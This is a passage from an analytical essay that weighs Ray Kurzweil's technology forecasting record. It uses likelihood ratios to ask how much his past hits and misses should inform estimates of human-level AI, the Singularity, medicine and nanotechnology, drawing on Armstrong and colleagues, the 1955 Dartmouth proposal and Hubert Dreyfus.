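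### From gadgets to a new kind of world

Even a fair score for Kurzweil's forecasts about phones and translation software would be weak evidence of how well he can predict a transition in which machines take over most thinking and decisions. He could learn from the successes and failures of companies that had sold portable devices for decades before he forecast better ones, but no one has comparable experience with a Singularity.

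How far ahead Kurzweil is forecasting also matters. If his score kept falling each decade by the same proportion as it did between his forecasts for 2009 and 2019, it would be about 14% at thirty years and 8% at forty. Two scores can't establish such a trend, and the Singularity is a broad claim, unlike most of the detailed statements in the 1999 book. But anyone who applies his 42% to a forecast made forty years ahead has to explain why his accuracy would not fall further.

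### What success in 2029 would add

Human-level AI by 2029 would strengthen Kurzweil's record far more than another successful forecast about screens. Suppose that in 1999 a forecaster with real insight had a 40% chance of getting such an early date right, and one without it had a 5% chance. The forecaster with insight would then be eight times as likely to succeed. On an easy forecast that the first would get right 95% of the time and the second 90%, the forecaster with insight would be only 1.06 times as likely to succeed. It would take nearly forty independent successes of the easy kind to provide as much evidence of insight as one success in 2029.

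On the same assumptions, a miss would have a ratio of 60 ÷ 95, or 0.63. A miss would therefore count against him less than a success would count in his favor, because most people expected him to be wrong. A near miss in 2031 would also be quite different from a total failure, though both would lose points under strict scoring.

If human-level AI arrives when Kurzweil predicted, he could still be right for partly the wrong reasons, because AI has not developed in the way his brain comparison implied. The AI's abilities would also be much better evidence about the next twenty years than the fact that he had predicted it.

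### His confidence and his direction

Kurzweil grades his own forecasts generously, which is more reason to distrust his confidence than his sense of where technology is heading. Armstrong and colleagues reason that his fairly good results for 2009 support his main model, in which computing trends continue, while his poor self-assessment suggests that he doesn't use feedback well. They therefore recommend paying more attention to the model than to his judgement. Psychologists have found that experts in other fields are also often better at building a simple model than at predicting case by case.

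But the two can't be separated completely. A forecaster who counts late and partial successes as correct has little reason to change his method, so the same errors can carry over into his next forecasts. Kurzweil has extended similar curves since 1990, and he has repeatedly pushed back the date when he expects medicine to outpace ageing without becoming much more cautious. His certainty that the Singularity will come in the 2040s should therefore add almost nothing to the case for it. A reader who finds the computing trend convincing should estimate a date from current measurements, with a wide range around it.

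### Does direct evidence replace the record?

By late 2026, people can test how capable AI is. Someone who has seen the evidence about chip prices, benchmarks, paid work and the automation of research would learn almost nothing more about what AI can do now by reading the scores of Kurzweil's forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues rank empirical evidence above expert opinion, but in 2014 they added that AI forecasters had very little of it. Forecasters would have much more today.

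Using both kinds of evidence also risks counting one fact twice, because the success of language models is a reason both to expect more from AI and to think better of Kurzweil. Someone who raises an estimate from 10% to 20% because of what language models can do, and then multiplies by 1.5 because Kurzweil foresaw such machines, is using some of the same evidence again. For anyone who has followed recent progress, the ratio for AI capabilities should therefore be very close to 1.

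Kurzweil's record still matters where direct evidence is scarce. No measurement made in 2026 can show how well a treatment for ageing will work in people over the next thirty years, or when a robot the size of a blood cell will work inside a brain. His past forecasts on these subjects were much too early. His record on medicine and nanotechnology therefore gives no reason to raise a 5% estimate for brain-connecting nanobots in the 2030s that was made before hearing his view. If the estimate was partly based on his enthusiasm, it should be lowered.

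Kurzweil's record also matters for judging how fast people will adopt new technology. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post, suggests that futurists are much better at predicting what will be technically possible than when it will arrive, what it will do to society or which products will sell. This is an impression from reading many old forecasts, not a systematic study, but Kurzweil's forecasts about keyboards and teaching fit it well.

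Patrick Dixon made the same kind of mistake in 1998. He correctly predicted that telephone lines would get cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. Instead, people bought mobile phones and faster internet connections. A forecaster could likewise predict the price of computation correctly and still be wrong about which jobs people will hand to machines.

Brooks says that research, hype, deployment and changes to the whole economy move at different speeds. Kurzweil tends to treat them as one. His record is therefore a good reason to allow extra years between a working technology and a transformed society.

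### Late is not impossible

Kurzweil's missed deadlines make an early Singularity less likely, but they are almost no evidence that a transition on that scale can't happen. We would expect equally many missed deadlines whether the transition was impossible or just slower than he thought. The likelihood ratio for a Singularity by 2045 could therefore be below 1, while the ratio for one ever happening stays near 1.

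In 1955, for example, the organisers of the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave AI its name, proposed that ten people spend two months working out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these that summer. Armstrong and colleagues note that the proposal would have looked like the most reliable forecast available, because some of the world's best computer scientists had helped write it. It was wrong by decades, though machines now use language fluently and prove theorems that people could not.

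The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw the problem much sooner than the experts did. In 1965 he pointed out that AI researchers kept having early successes, making grand claims and then getting stuck. He was right that their dates were far too optimistic, and he correctly predicted that computers would struggle with the ambiguity of human language. But he was wrong to conclude that digital computers could go little further. He suggested that "the boundary may be near" for them, and that nobody could do anything directly towards making them intelligent.
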